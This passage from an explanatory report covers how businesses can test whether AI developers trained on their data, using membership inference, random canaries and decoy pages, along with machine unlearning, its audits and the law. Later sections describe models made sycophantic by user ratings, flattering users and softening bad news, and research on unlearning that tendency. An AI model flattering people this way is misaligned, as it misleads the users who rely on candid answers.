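Hayes and colleagues tested whether more powerful methods would do better. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them for each main attack. When the target model was trained on a typical amount of data for its size and saw each document once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

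Repetition made documents easier to detect. Detection had an AUC of 0.62 for a small model trained once on its data, compared with 0.74 for one trained twice on half as much data. But even the most confident predictions were often wrong. For one model, half of the documents tested were training data, but 287 of the 1,000 that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data were not.

In 2026, Shi and colleagues ran 18 tests for detecting training data on the open OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. Real chatbot conversations from WildChat resemble a firm's chat logs more closely than web pages do. For these conversations, the average AUC across tests was 0.60 when they were in the fine-tuning data and 0.50, no better than guessing, when they were in the preference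 data.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most precise measurement of how one exposure to a document affects a model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents, added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data, and reran one training stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original OLMo run served as the comparison, since its training data were the same except for the substitutions.

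Training once on new documents raised the average log-probability of their tokens by 0.022, or about 2% in probability, compared with the held-out partner. The change was in the expected direction in 85.4% of pairs. But documents varied so much that a test using the twin as its reference identified only 3.8% of the training documents at a 1% false positive rate. No test without a reference model identified more than 1.6%.

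Adjusting for the noise in each document's score increased the detection rate to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document also helped, and caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. That result required a nearly perfect reference model and comparable posts that the developer had not trained on. Short, formulaic business messages might also be easier to detect than long reports.

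The test worked better on documents that were repeated in the training data. Among scientific papers, it caught 6% of those that appeared once, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The last two rates are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the traces, and documents from early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect. But fine-tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning afterwards left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on post-training to hide what a model learned earlier.

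### Testing a whole collection

A firm usually wants to know whether the developer used its data at all, rather than whether it used one particular ledger. Dataset inference tests this by combining weak evidence from many documents. With matched pairs, the tester subtracts the score of each held-out document from the score of its partner and calculates:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of pairs)

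In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference was 0.0221 and the standard deviation was 0.0309. The average difference is about 0.7 times its standard error with one pair and about 2.6 times with 13 pairs, which is above the 1.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. A test with 13 pairs would detect the training about 80% of the time.

The number of pairs depends heavily on the reference model.

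| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

These results make dataset inference the more promising approach for a business, but they also show that it can produce false positives. Training on scientific papers made the model better at predicting other scientific papers it had never seen. That improvement, 0.042 per token, was larger than the 0.023 gained from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

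A careless test could also flag a developer that trained on other companies' ledgers but never used this firm's data. Adding more ledgers to the test would not help, since the bias affects them all. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes the same weakness in a standard form of dataset inference, which compares suspect text with unseen text and can produce false positives if the two sets differ. Another version avoids the need for unseen text by generating artificial endings for the firm's documents and comparing them with the real ones, but the artificial endings must resemble the real ones closely enough.

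If a collection fails the test, the firm may want to know which documents the developer used. Niu and colleagues provide a method for listing suspected documents while limiting the expected share that are listed wrongly. The method still needs comparable documents that the developer did not use. It also needs documents whose status the tester already knows, in order to learn how to combine several scores. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply that information, but the firm would then have to trust the developer it is testing.

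### The missing false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would still not provide proof. To convince a judge, an accuser needs to know how often the test would give a positive result for a model trained without the data. Measuring that would mean repeating the developer's training many times without the data. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model would cost too much.

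Testing the same model on other documents is not an adequate substitute. A model might predict one ledger unusually well for reasons unrelated to training on it, and a low false positive rate on other ledgers would not rule that out.

Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't reliably show whether a model trained on the text, because publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from reviews and fan sites.

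This last objection is weaker for a private ledger, which has no reviews or fan sites. But the firm's clients may still appear in public records, and its forms may resemble those of other firms. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often misidentify data that closely resembles training data as training data. If another firm's engagement letter were in the training pool, a test could wrongly flag this firm's nearly identical letter.

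### Random canaries

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to plant something random in the data beforehand. A canary is a unique random text planted in data so that later traces of it can be tested statistically. For a ledger, it might work like this:

1. The firm writes a list of 1,000 invented supplier names.
2. It draws one at random and includes it in the ledgers it sends to the model.
3. It keeps the other 999 names off every computer that the developer or a web crawler could reach.
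4. After the developer releases a new model, the firm measures the model's loss on all 1,000 names in the same sentence.

If the planted name has the lowest loss, the p-value is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. A model that had not learned from the ledgers might still assign lower loss to some names than to others, but because the firm drew the planted name at random, there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would be the name with the lowest loss. In general, a test that flags a canary when it ranks among the top k of N equally likely texts has a false positive rate of at most k ÷ N. The firm doesn't need a reference model or any knowledge of the developer's other data.

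This calculation is valid only if the draw was random and the choice of name could not have affected the model by another route. If the accountant mentioned the invented supplier on a public forum, the model could have learned it there. The firm should also record the list and the draw with someone independent, so that it can't choose a convenient name after seeing the results.

A model may memorize a single canary too weakly for it to rank first in its list, but several canaries together can still provide evidence. Suppose the firm plants 20 canaries, each drawn from its own list. If the developer did not train on any of them, each has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5% of its list, so on average one will. The probability that five or more will is about 0.3%.

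A canary made of random characters is easy to recognize as unique, but a developer's filters may remove it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes having a language model write canaries that resemble the surrounding data. In its experiments on Enron emails, the model's temperature setting controlled how unusual the canaries were, from ordinary prose to nearly random tokens. For the firm, a believable invoice from an invented supplier would probably survive filtering better than a line of gibberish.

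Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark text by using a secret random key to favor certain words, then check whether the model's output favors them too. Or the owner can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. Failure to reproduce a passage is much weaker evidence that the passage wasn't used. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest to extract of the documents LiRA identified most successfully would take about 230,000 attempts.

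### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books. It used 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Each book has free preview sections and paid sections.

In a multiple-choice test called DE-COP, researchers showed a model a paragraph from a book and three AI-written paraphrases of it, then asked which was verbatim. They repeated each question with all 24 orderings of the options to cancel out any preference for an answer position. They then averaged the results for each book and compared books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it.

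For the paid sections, GPT-4o's scores separated the earlier books from the later ones with an AUC of 0.82. The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54, both close to guessing. Shuffling the "before" and "after" labels produced a result as high as GPT-4o's only 1.4% of the time. The result persisted when the researchers left out any one book or used other models to write the paraphrases.

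The GPT-4o comparison was small, however. It used 24 books, only five of them from after the cutoff, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.96. Parts of two of those five books had been released before the cutoff. If OpenAI trained on those parts, the true difference between seen and unseen books would be larger than the measured one.

Splitting the books by date raises the same problem as in the early benchmarks, because changes in language over time could also separate the two groups. DE-COP reduces this problem by comparing each paragraph with paraphrases about the same subject, and dividing the books at earlier false cutoffs produced weaker separation. GPT-4o Mini provides another check, because it has the same cutoff as GPT-4o and should also be affected by changes in language. But a smaller model may also remember less, so its low score doesn't show that dates had no effect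 on GPT-4o. Shuffling the labels can't rule out a date effect either, since the real labels would still divide older books from newer ones.

GPT-4o also scored higher on paid sections than on free ones, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.64. The researchers now treat this difference as secondary evidence that OpenAI had obtained complete books rather than previews. The free sections consist largely of chapter openings, and when the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paid passage after it, GPT-4o scored no higher on the paid passages.

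Even if GPT-4o had learned the paid text, the test cannot show how OpenAI obtained it. All the books were in LibGen, a collection of pirated books, and people may also have quoted passages online or pasted them into ChatGPT.

One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, is chief executive of O'Reilly Media, and the O'Reilly Foundation partly funded the work. The study gives reason to suspect that OpenAI used the books, but Rosenblat and colleagues call the findings preliminary. A random canary in each paid chapter would have made the evidence much easier to interpret.

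### Testing a company's chat logs

A company's chat logs are harder to test for than published books. A developer that broke its promise might train on each conversation only once, which leaves a weak trace. It would probably also filter the logs first, and if it removed names and account numbers to protect privacy, it could remove the canaries too.

The developer might also reformat or paraphrase the text. Banaei and colleagues tested a mild version of this with scientific papers. When the model had trained on text from the papers' source files, the effect on text from their PDFs was only about 35% as large as on the source text. A summary that kept a ledger's facts but none of its wording could leave even less for a loss-based test to find.

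Most of these tests require the probability of each token in the firm's own text, but many APIs return only the model's answer or the probabilities of tokens it generates. The firm can still use multiple-choice tests like DE-COP or sample many answers, though both cost more. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) proposes a method that needs only generated text. The tester questions a model about a person or organization and judges from its answers whether it trained on related information. If the firm asks about a client, a positive result could come from a news article in the training data, so the method can't establish a breach unless the information was private.

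Reinforcement learning also makes outside testing harder because it rewards the model's own answers instead of teaching it to predict the customer's text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment that put 64 known mathematics problems among 640 reinforcement-learning prompts. After training, the model solved 17% of the known problems and 8.8% of comparable held-out ones, but likelihood-based tests had little to detect. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) instead looks for reasoning that has become less varied on prompts the model has trained on. Both papers deal with problems whose answers a program can check, and most business conversations don't contain such problems.

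Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, designed a test for reinforcement learning on documents that customers share with a model. The tester puts a rare marker in some documents and rewards answers to those documents that contain a distinctive pattern, such as a short sequence of emojis. If the developer trains on the documents together with the feedback, the model may learn to associate the marker with the pattern. The tester then measures:

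average [log probability of the pattern with the marker − log probability of the pattern without it]

Chen and colleagues simulated 50 developers that followed the rule and 50 that broke it, with canaries in 1% of the training examples. On a question-answering task, the test caught 67% of the violators at a 10% false positive rate, though the confidence interval ran from 33% to 77%. A positive result would be right 87% of the time if half of all developers broke the rule, but about 6% of the time if one in a hundred did. Getting canaries into 1% of the training examples would take hundreds or thousands of conversations that get past the developer's filters, so a large company could try this more easily than a small one.

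Because the test relies on feedback, a canary planted in a rated conversation on one of Claude's business plans could enter the training pool legitimately. The test would work better if the canary were in a file that Claude reads through a connector, since the raw file stays excluded even when the conversation is rated. The canary would have to stay out of both the user's question and Claude's answer.

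For ordinary training on text, a firm could adapt Banaei and colleagues' coin-flip method. It could write pairs of invented ledgers, flip a coin to decide which ledger in each pair to send, and keep the other offline until a new model comes out. The firm could then compare the new model's scores on the sent and withheld ledgers, using a model from before the experiment as a reference if one is still available. The coin flips make the comparison fair even if the developer trained on similar ledgers from other firms. The 87 pairs in the table are a rough guide at best, since a commercial model may differ from its predecessor by much more than one training stage.

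The firm can use each pair only once, because running the test through the API gives the developer both ledgers.

### Decoy pages

Website owners can also set a trap by creating a decoy page that robots.txt forbids crawlers from opening. Ordinary visitors have no reason to find the page, because the owner has not published its address elsewhere. A request for it in the server's log is evidence that someone ignored the rule. The owner still has to check who sent the request, since a crawler can use another company's name.

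A visit shows that the developer collected a page, but not that it trained a model on it. The developer might discard the page, use it in a search index or fetch it to answer one user's question. If a chatbot later repeats the page's text, it may have just looked the page up. To rule that out, the owner would have to repeat the question with web access turned off.

Adding a canary to the decoy links evidence of crawling to evidence of training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a random string hidden in a page's code, where crawlers can collect it but readers don't see it. The server could give each crawler a different string and record which one it sent. The log would then show which crawler collected the page, and a model's unusually low loss on that crawler's string would be evidence that the model had trained on that copy or on something derived from it.

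Business data needs a different trap because the customer deliberately sends it to the developer. A company can put a unique web link in a confidential ledger and watch for visits. A visit would suggest that a person or program had opened the file and followed the link, which might matter if the developer had promised that no human would review the data. It would not show that anyone had trained a model on the ledger.

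### Positive and negative results

A positive result can refute a no-training promise because the promise allows no exceptions beyond those in the contract. If a randomly drawn supplier name ranks first among 1,000, chance is a poor explanation, and the developer has to offer another. An employee may have pasted the ledger into a personal account or rated the conversation, for example. The firm can prepare for this by turning off ratings and planting different canaries in places such as its API traffic, staff chats and connected files. A strong trace of the API canary alone would then be hard to explain without a breach.

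A negative result changes the firm's estimate much less. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a particular ledger, a negative result from a test that catches 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false positive rate lowers that probability only to 49.3%. The test would usually miss the ledger even if the developer had trained on it. A negative result from a test as sensitive as Chen and colleagues' would still leave a probability of about 27%.

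Testing a whole collection can lower the probability, but only for the text, model and kind of training that the test covers. The developer may have filtered out the canaries and kept the rest of the ledgers. It may also have trained an unreleased model on the ledgers, or may use them later if it still stores them.

Outsiders also rarely know how sensitive a test is on a commercial model. They could find out if the developer trained on canaries from a customer who had agreed to it, using the same filters and number of passes as for other conversations. If the test detected those canaries but not the excluded ones, that would be strong evidence that the excluded data were not used. The developer would have to cooperate, and the firm would have to trust that the developer had treated both sets of data as described.

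## Removing data after training and auditing the removal

Suppose a freelance accountant on a personal Claude plan allows training, pastes in a client's ledger and later opts out. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company then excludes the accountant's new and stored chats from future training runs. But opting out doesn't remove the ledger from models already trained on it or from training already under way.

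Training that began before a user opts out can affect models released long afterward. heise's *Opt-out required* reported in 2025 that Anthropic justified its five-year retention period by its long development cycles, since models released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. A model released a year after an accountant opts out may therefore still have learned from a ledger the accountant had shared.

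OpenAI promises less. After an opt-out, it will not train on new conversations, and OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* italicizes "new". That wording leaves the company free to keep using the conversations it already has. Neither company's opt-out removes a conversation from a model already trained on it. That would require unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data.

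### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so a developer that trains twice on the same data gets two slightly different models. Retraining without the ledger could therefore produce any of a range of models, some more probable than others. Exact unlearning produces each of these models with the same probability as retraining would. The simplest exact method is to delete the ledger from the training data and retrain from scratch.

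Approximate unlearning only has to come close to that distribution. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, define "close" with two numbers, ε and δ:

probability that the unlearned model has a property ≤ e^ε × probability that a retrained model has it + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped, and for every property anyone could test and every set of data the developer might remove. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, no property is more than about 1.11 times as likely in one model as in the other. Someone who started out 50% sure which of the two models they had could become at most 52.5% sure. If ε is 5, they could become 99.3% sure. Certified methods come with a mathematical proof that ε and δ stay below stated limits.

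### Retraining in shards

Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost too much. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe a cheaper form of exact unlearning called SISA:

1. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard.
3. It combines the models' outputs to answer a question.
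4. When someone asks for a deletion, it removes their data and retrains only the models whose shards contained them.

Suppose a developer splits its training data into ten shards and trains a separate model on each, at $1 million per model. Removing one document then means retraining one model for $1 million instead of all ten for $10 million. But if a firm has 20 documents scattered at random, they will fall in about 8.8 shards on average, and removing them will cost about $8.8 million, nearly as much as starting again. The developer can avoid this by keeping each customer's data in a single shard.

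The method reduces model quality because each model learns from only a tenth of the data. A developer also has to choose it before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can't be applied to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. FlexOlmo, the shared model with a separate expert for each data owner, has the same limitation, although deleting an expert requires no retraining.

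### Changing the weights or hiding the output

Most methods for language models start from the finished model and adjust its weights. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the ledger

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the developer takes many such steps, the model may become bad at all ledgers. A method called GradDiff therefore also trains on data the developer wants to keep, and minimizes:

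loss on data to keep − loss on data to forget

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) describes several methods related to this one. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the unwanted text as a rejected answer, with no preferred answer. RMU pushes the model's internal activity in random directions when it processes the unwanted material. These methods take much less compute than retraining, but they don't come with a proof that the data's influence is gone.

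Output suppression restricts what a model says without trying to remove that influence. A developer might add a filter that blocks any answer containing the client's name, or train the model to refuse questions about the client. Bogen and colleagues argue that many methods sold as unlearning are output suppression. The developer may even have to keep the client's name so that a filter can recognize it.

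### What an audit has to check

An audit of whether a model has forgotten the ledger has to cover several things:

- verbatim recall: whether the model can complete lines of the ledger word for word
- knowledge: whether it can answer questions about the client's rent in other words
- membership signals: whether it still predicts the ledger unusually well, as a membership inference test would measure
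- retained ability: whether it checks other ledgers as well as it did before
- recovery: whether the content returns after further training or compression

Two benchmarks from 2024 established much of this pattern. TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, whom a model could not have learned about anywhere else. Researchers train a model on this material and then try to remove some of the authors. MUSE runs a similar test with news articles and books, and measures recall, knowledge and membership signals separately. Sondej and colleagues note that neither benchmark originally tested whether further training could recover the removed material. Both also insert the material just before removing it, which may make removal look more durable than it would be for text from the original training.

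An audit's result also depends on how the auditor questions the model. Many audits check only the model's most likely answer, although products usually pick each word partly at random. *Leak@k* (2025) examines what information repeated sampling can recover. Once a model produces the first piece of a sensitive answer, the rest can become much more likely. If a model gives the client's rent in 2% of its answers, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) recommends asking each question in several wordings and counting the worst result, because testing only one wording can greatly overstate how much a model has forgotten.

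A high score after further training on the ledger proves little by itself, because any model can learn the ledger that way. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, gives the unlearned model and a model that never saw the data the same amount of training on related material that leaves out the test questions. If the unlearned model consistently recovers the answers faster, it probably retained some of the original information.

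Compression can bring removed content back without any training. Companies often store each weight with fewer bits so that a model runs more cheaply. Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. Both numbers round to 0.5, so compression undoes the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes this mechanism. The problem particularly affects unlearning methods that make small changes to protect the model's other abilities.

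In the Llama 2 tests reported in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), models compressed to 8 bits generally behaved much like uncompressed ones. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent seemed to persist even after 4-bit compression, but such methods can score well on forgetting by badly damaging the rest of the model.

Newer methods hold up better under compression, though not always completely. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports MUSE benchmark scores for its own method before and after 4-bit compression. For the removed news articles, the verbatim recall score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and the knowledge score from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose for the removed books. An auditor should therefore test both the version the developer edited and the compressed version that customers will use.

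### How reliable the audits are

An audit's measurements can be wrong. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, checked 12 measures on models whose training data they knew. They trained 30 small Llama models on 400 of TOFU's questions and answers, in various formats, and 30 others on similar data without those facts. A good measure should score the two groups differently. From a collection of about 400 models, the researchers then took models that seemed to have forgotten the facts and tested whether the measures still indicated forgetting after 4-bit compression and after retraining on the facts.

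| Measure | Separates the two groups (AUC) | Survives compression | Survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| How little of an answer the model needs to complete it | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Probability of true answers relative to false ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Loss-based membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

A score of 1 in the last two columns means the verdict held up fully. The membership test was good at identifying models that had learned the facts, but its "forgotten" verdicts often didn't last. A developer that relied on this test alone might certify that a ledger was gone and then bring back the evidence by compressing the model.

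Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods and found that a method can make a model forget too much. A model that had never seen the data scored 0.31 for forgetting, because it could still get some answers partly right. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, scored 0.32 and preserved the model's other abilities. GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting but only 0.003 for privacy, where the model that had never seen the data scored 1. If a model does far worse on one client's ledger than a model that never saw it, the gap suggests that someone removed the ledger.

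Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that puts a number on the failure. For an image classifier, it worked like this:

1. They set aside 4,500 images, trained the model on a random half of them along with other data, and then applied an unlearning method to remove that half.
2. An auditing program, which had practiced on 50 earlier runs, examined the unlearned model. It picked 1,500 images that it thought the model had learned and forgotten, and 1,500 that it thought the model had never seen.
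3. They repeated this ten times and counted the correct guesses. Perfect unlearning would leave the program guessing, with about half of its answers right.
4. From the excess of correct guesses they calculated a lower bound on ε.

They ran a similar audit on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays.

| Method | Lower bound on ε, images | Lower bound on ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | About 0 | Not tested |
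| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the remaining data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 4.18 |

An ε of 80 offers no meaningful protection, since e^80 is a number with 35 digits. The worst result on images came from the Hessian-based method, even though it has a proof. This method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate what the weights would have been without the data. Its proof assumes that the loss is convex, or roughly shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the proof's guarantee does not apply to it.

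The result of about 0 for model clipping is harder to interpret, because a lower bound can show that unlearning failed but not that it worked. Sarmasarkar and colleagues got the same result even when they set the method to guarantee only that ε would be below 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. Either the method works much better than its proof requires or the audit was too weak to detect a failure. The models were also tiny by current standards, and gradient ascent did far better on Shakespeare than on images, so we can't safely assume that either set of results would hold for a commercial chatbot.

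### Why the weights cannot prove removal

The auditors in these experiments controlled the training. A customer would more likely receive a developer's assurance, perhaps with access to the new weights. Thudi and colleagues argue that no inspection of the final weights can prove that a developer removed a document:

1. Developers train on small batches of documents. Each batch moves the weights by the average of the changes that its documents call for.
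2. Different batches can have nearly the same average. For a single weight, a ledger that calls for +3 and an email that calls for +1 produce a change of 2. A memo that calls for +2.5 and a report that calls for +1.5 produce the same change.
3. A developer could therefore arrive at the same weights with the ledger or without it.
4. So even if an auditor shows that someone could have reached these weights without the ledger, that doesn't show that the developer did.

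Because other data might have produced the same weights, a definition of unlearning that compares only the weights would let a developer leave the model untouched and claim to have unlearned the ledger. Thudi and colleagues also showed that a developer could forge its training record by replacing each batch that contained the ledger with a similar batch that did not. They conclude that an auditor has to examine the unlearning procedure, and that the developer has to supply evidence that it carried it out.

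Later research makes forgery look harder. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated recorded training steps to measure how much ordinary hardware and software effects changed the results. The errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so a verifier who repeated the steps would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, randomly chosen data, as opposed to data engineered for the purpose, would almost never work as a forgery.

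These replies strengthen the case for auditing records, but they do not weaken the argument about weights. Suliman and colleagues' verifier needs the intermediate weights and the batch for every step it checks, and a developer would be reluctant to give these to a customer. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a developer show it had followed the unlearning procedure without revealing the data or the weights.

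Tests of a model's behavior can still catch failures. If a supposedly cleaned model reproduces the accountant's private ledger, the removal failed or the developer had another copy. As with membership tests, a negative result is much weaker evidence that the removal worked.

### Unlearning and the law

Even a perfect audit would not settle whether a developer had met its legal duties. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their personal data. Bogen and colleagues say it is an open question how far this right applies to trained models. They also argue that removing data and suppressing output serve different purposes, and that neither can replace the other.

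If the complaint is that a developer used data without permission, as when it breaks a no-training promise, the relevant remedy is removal. If the data were a client's ledger, for example, a filter that hides the client's name would not help, because the developer would still benefit from the ledger. It may not matter, however, if the retrained model can work out similar facts from data the developer was entitled to use.

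If the complaint is that the model reveals something private, removal may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records. When someone gives it a few public details about that person, it infers their health from what it learned about similar people. Similarly, a model that had never seen the client's ledger might guess the client's rent from the address and the type of business.

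Someone also has to decide what counts as the client's data. The developer might delete the client's ledger but miss an email that quotes it, or delete every document that mentions the client and lose other people's work. Developing a model also takes much longer than the 45 days, extendable to 90, that California's privacy law gives businesses to answer a deletion request. A developer could collect requests and handle them together at its next retraining, but it might have missed the deadline by then.

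Courts and regulators sometimes accept less than removal. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results on the EU versions of its search engine, but not to delete the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues expect that authorities would judge suppression in AI models by whether the developer had made a reasonable effort.

US regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete whole models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete photos from people who had deactivated their accounts, along with any models or algorithms it had built even partly with users' photos, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight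 Watchers, had to pay $1.5 million and delete data that an app had collected from children without proper parental consent, along with the algorithms derived from that data.

Deleting a whole model avoids the question of what remains in its weights. The regulator still relies on the company to find every copy, but a false sworn statement carries legal penalties that a false claim on a help page does not. Neither case involved a general-purpose language model. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to erase an entire model at one person's request, since the model would also contain the contributions of thousands of others. A regulator would have a stronger case for deleting a model if its developer had broken a promise to business customers on a large scale.

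### Undoing a tendency

Suppose many users' ratings have made a model too agreeable, and one customer has its data removed. In the earlier invented example, the agreeable answer won 52.5% of comparisons. If this customer had supplied 1,000 of a million comparisons, all favoring the agreeable answer, removing them would lower that answer's share to 52.45%. The model would flatter people about as much as before. The unlearning would still have succeeded, because a model retrained without this customer's ratings would be just as agreeable.

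Removing everyone's ratings would do more. OpenAI came close to this when it returned to the previous version of GPT-4o, though that also undid the update's other changes. OpenAI could do this only because the problem was recent and it still had the earlier model.

Retraining without any user ratings would not remove sycophancy that came from other sources, such as OLMo 3's model-written preference data. Blank and colleagues also found that training on about 75,000 randomly chosen examples from that data made the model capitulate as much as training on all of it. The developers could therefore have discarded more than 70% of the data without making the model any less sycophantic.

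Some tendencies are concentrated in fewer examples. The filtering technique that failed in that experiment had earlier reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63% when the 30,000 most suspect examples were dropped. User ratings might also differ from model-written answers in this respect. For instance, a developer could probably find and remove many of the hearted goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned to overuse, but a slight general preference for agreement would be much harder to locate.

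A developer can also try to make the model unlearn the tendency itself. Sondej and colleagues did this with 250 examples of sycophancy, each paired with a harmless answer in a similar context so that the model would keep its ordinary politeness. They also tested removing knowledge and abusive behavior. After each removal, they trained the model for up to ten rounds on more examples of what they had removed, to see whether it came back.

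For abusive behavior, several older methods seemed to work about as well as RepSelect, the researchers' own method, before this retraining, but lost nearly all their effect after it. The researchers attribute this to where the changes fall inside the model. Older methods put 33% to 41% of their measured change into the patterns of activity that the unwanted examples share most with ordinary text, and retraining acts on the same patterns. RepSelect put only about 6% there. Across five datasets and three models, its lasting effect was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method.

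Those multiples are large partly because the older methods achieved so little. For abusive behavior, RepSelect left the probability of each token in an unwanted answer only about 13% below its original level after retraining. Over 50 tokens, that makes the whole answer about a thousandth as likely as it was. But a model can flatter an accountant in many ways, so making particular sentences improbable does not necessarily make flattery rare. Retraining can also happen in practice, and a firm that fine-tunes a corrected model on old reports that soften bad news might bring the habit back.

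Other methods correct a model's behavior without using anyone's records. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model generate examples of the behavior to be removed. The researchers add an instruction such as "You are a sycophantic assistant" to ordinary requests, collect the answers, and then train the model to be less likely to give those answers without the instruction.

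*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of questions. One asks for 2 + 2, and the other asks the same thing after the user says they prefer 5. The researchers train the model to respond to the second question as it did to the first. They collect fresh answers from the model itself, because answers from an older model could pass on that model's weaker abilities and outdated standards.

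A developer could use either method to make a model more candid about ledgers while the model still remembered the client's figures. The developer could also remove every trace of the ledger without making the model flatter users any less. The accountant who wants to hear about the duplicate rent needs the model's behavior corrected, which the developer can do without knowing whose ratings caused the problem. A more candid model wouldn't help the client who never agreed to training, because that client needs the ledger removed.

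## Indirect use of excluded data and the developer's own records

A developer could remove a client's ledger from its training data and still train on material derived from it, such as an invented ledger that repeats a mistake in the original. Tests that look for traces of the original text would probably miss this. The practice may break a no-training promise, depending on what the promise means, and detecting it would depend largely on the developer's own records.

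### Three readings of the promise

"We do not train on your data" could mean any of the following:

- no original records: the customer's prompts and files, and the model's answers to them, were not in the training set
- no derived data: the training set also contained nothing that came from those records, such as summaries, labels, synthetic examples or the outputs of a model trained on them
- no influence: the model is the same as it would have been if the customer had never sent the data

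Contract wording tends to best fit the reading that only the original records are excluded from training. Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' "inputs or outputs" by default, and an invented ledger modeled on a real one is arguably neither. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets OpenAI run business data through automated classifiers, partly to learn how customers use its services. The clause treats the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the business data. The clause doesn't give OpenAI permission to train, but a promise not to train on business data would not clearly cover the labels.

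Differential privacy is a mathematical version of the no-influence reading. It applies the formula for approximate unlearning to training itself. Take two datasets that differ by one record. For any property the finished model might have:

probability of the property with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. Suppose training without the ledger has a 10% chance of producing a model that names the client when asked. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, adding the ledger can raise that chance to at most about 27%. With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 11%. To enforce such limits, developers cap how much any one example can change the weights, and they add random noise to each update.

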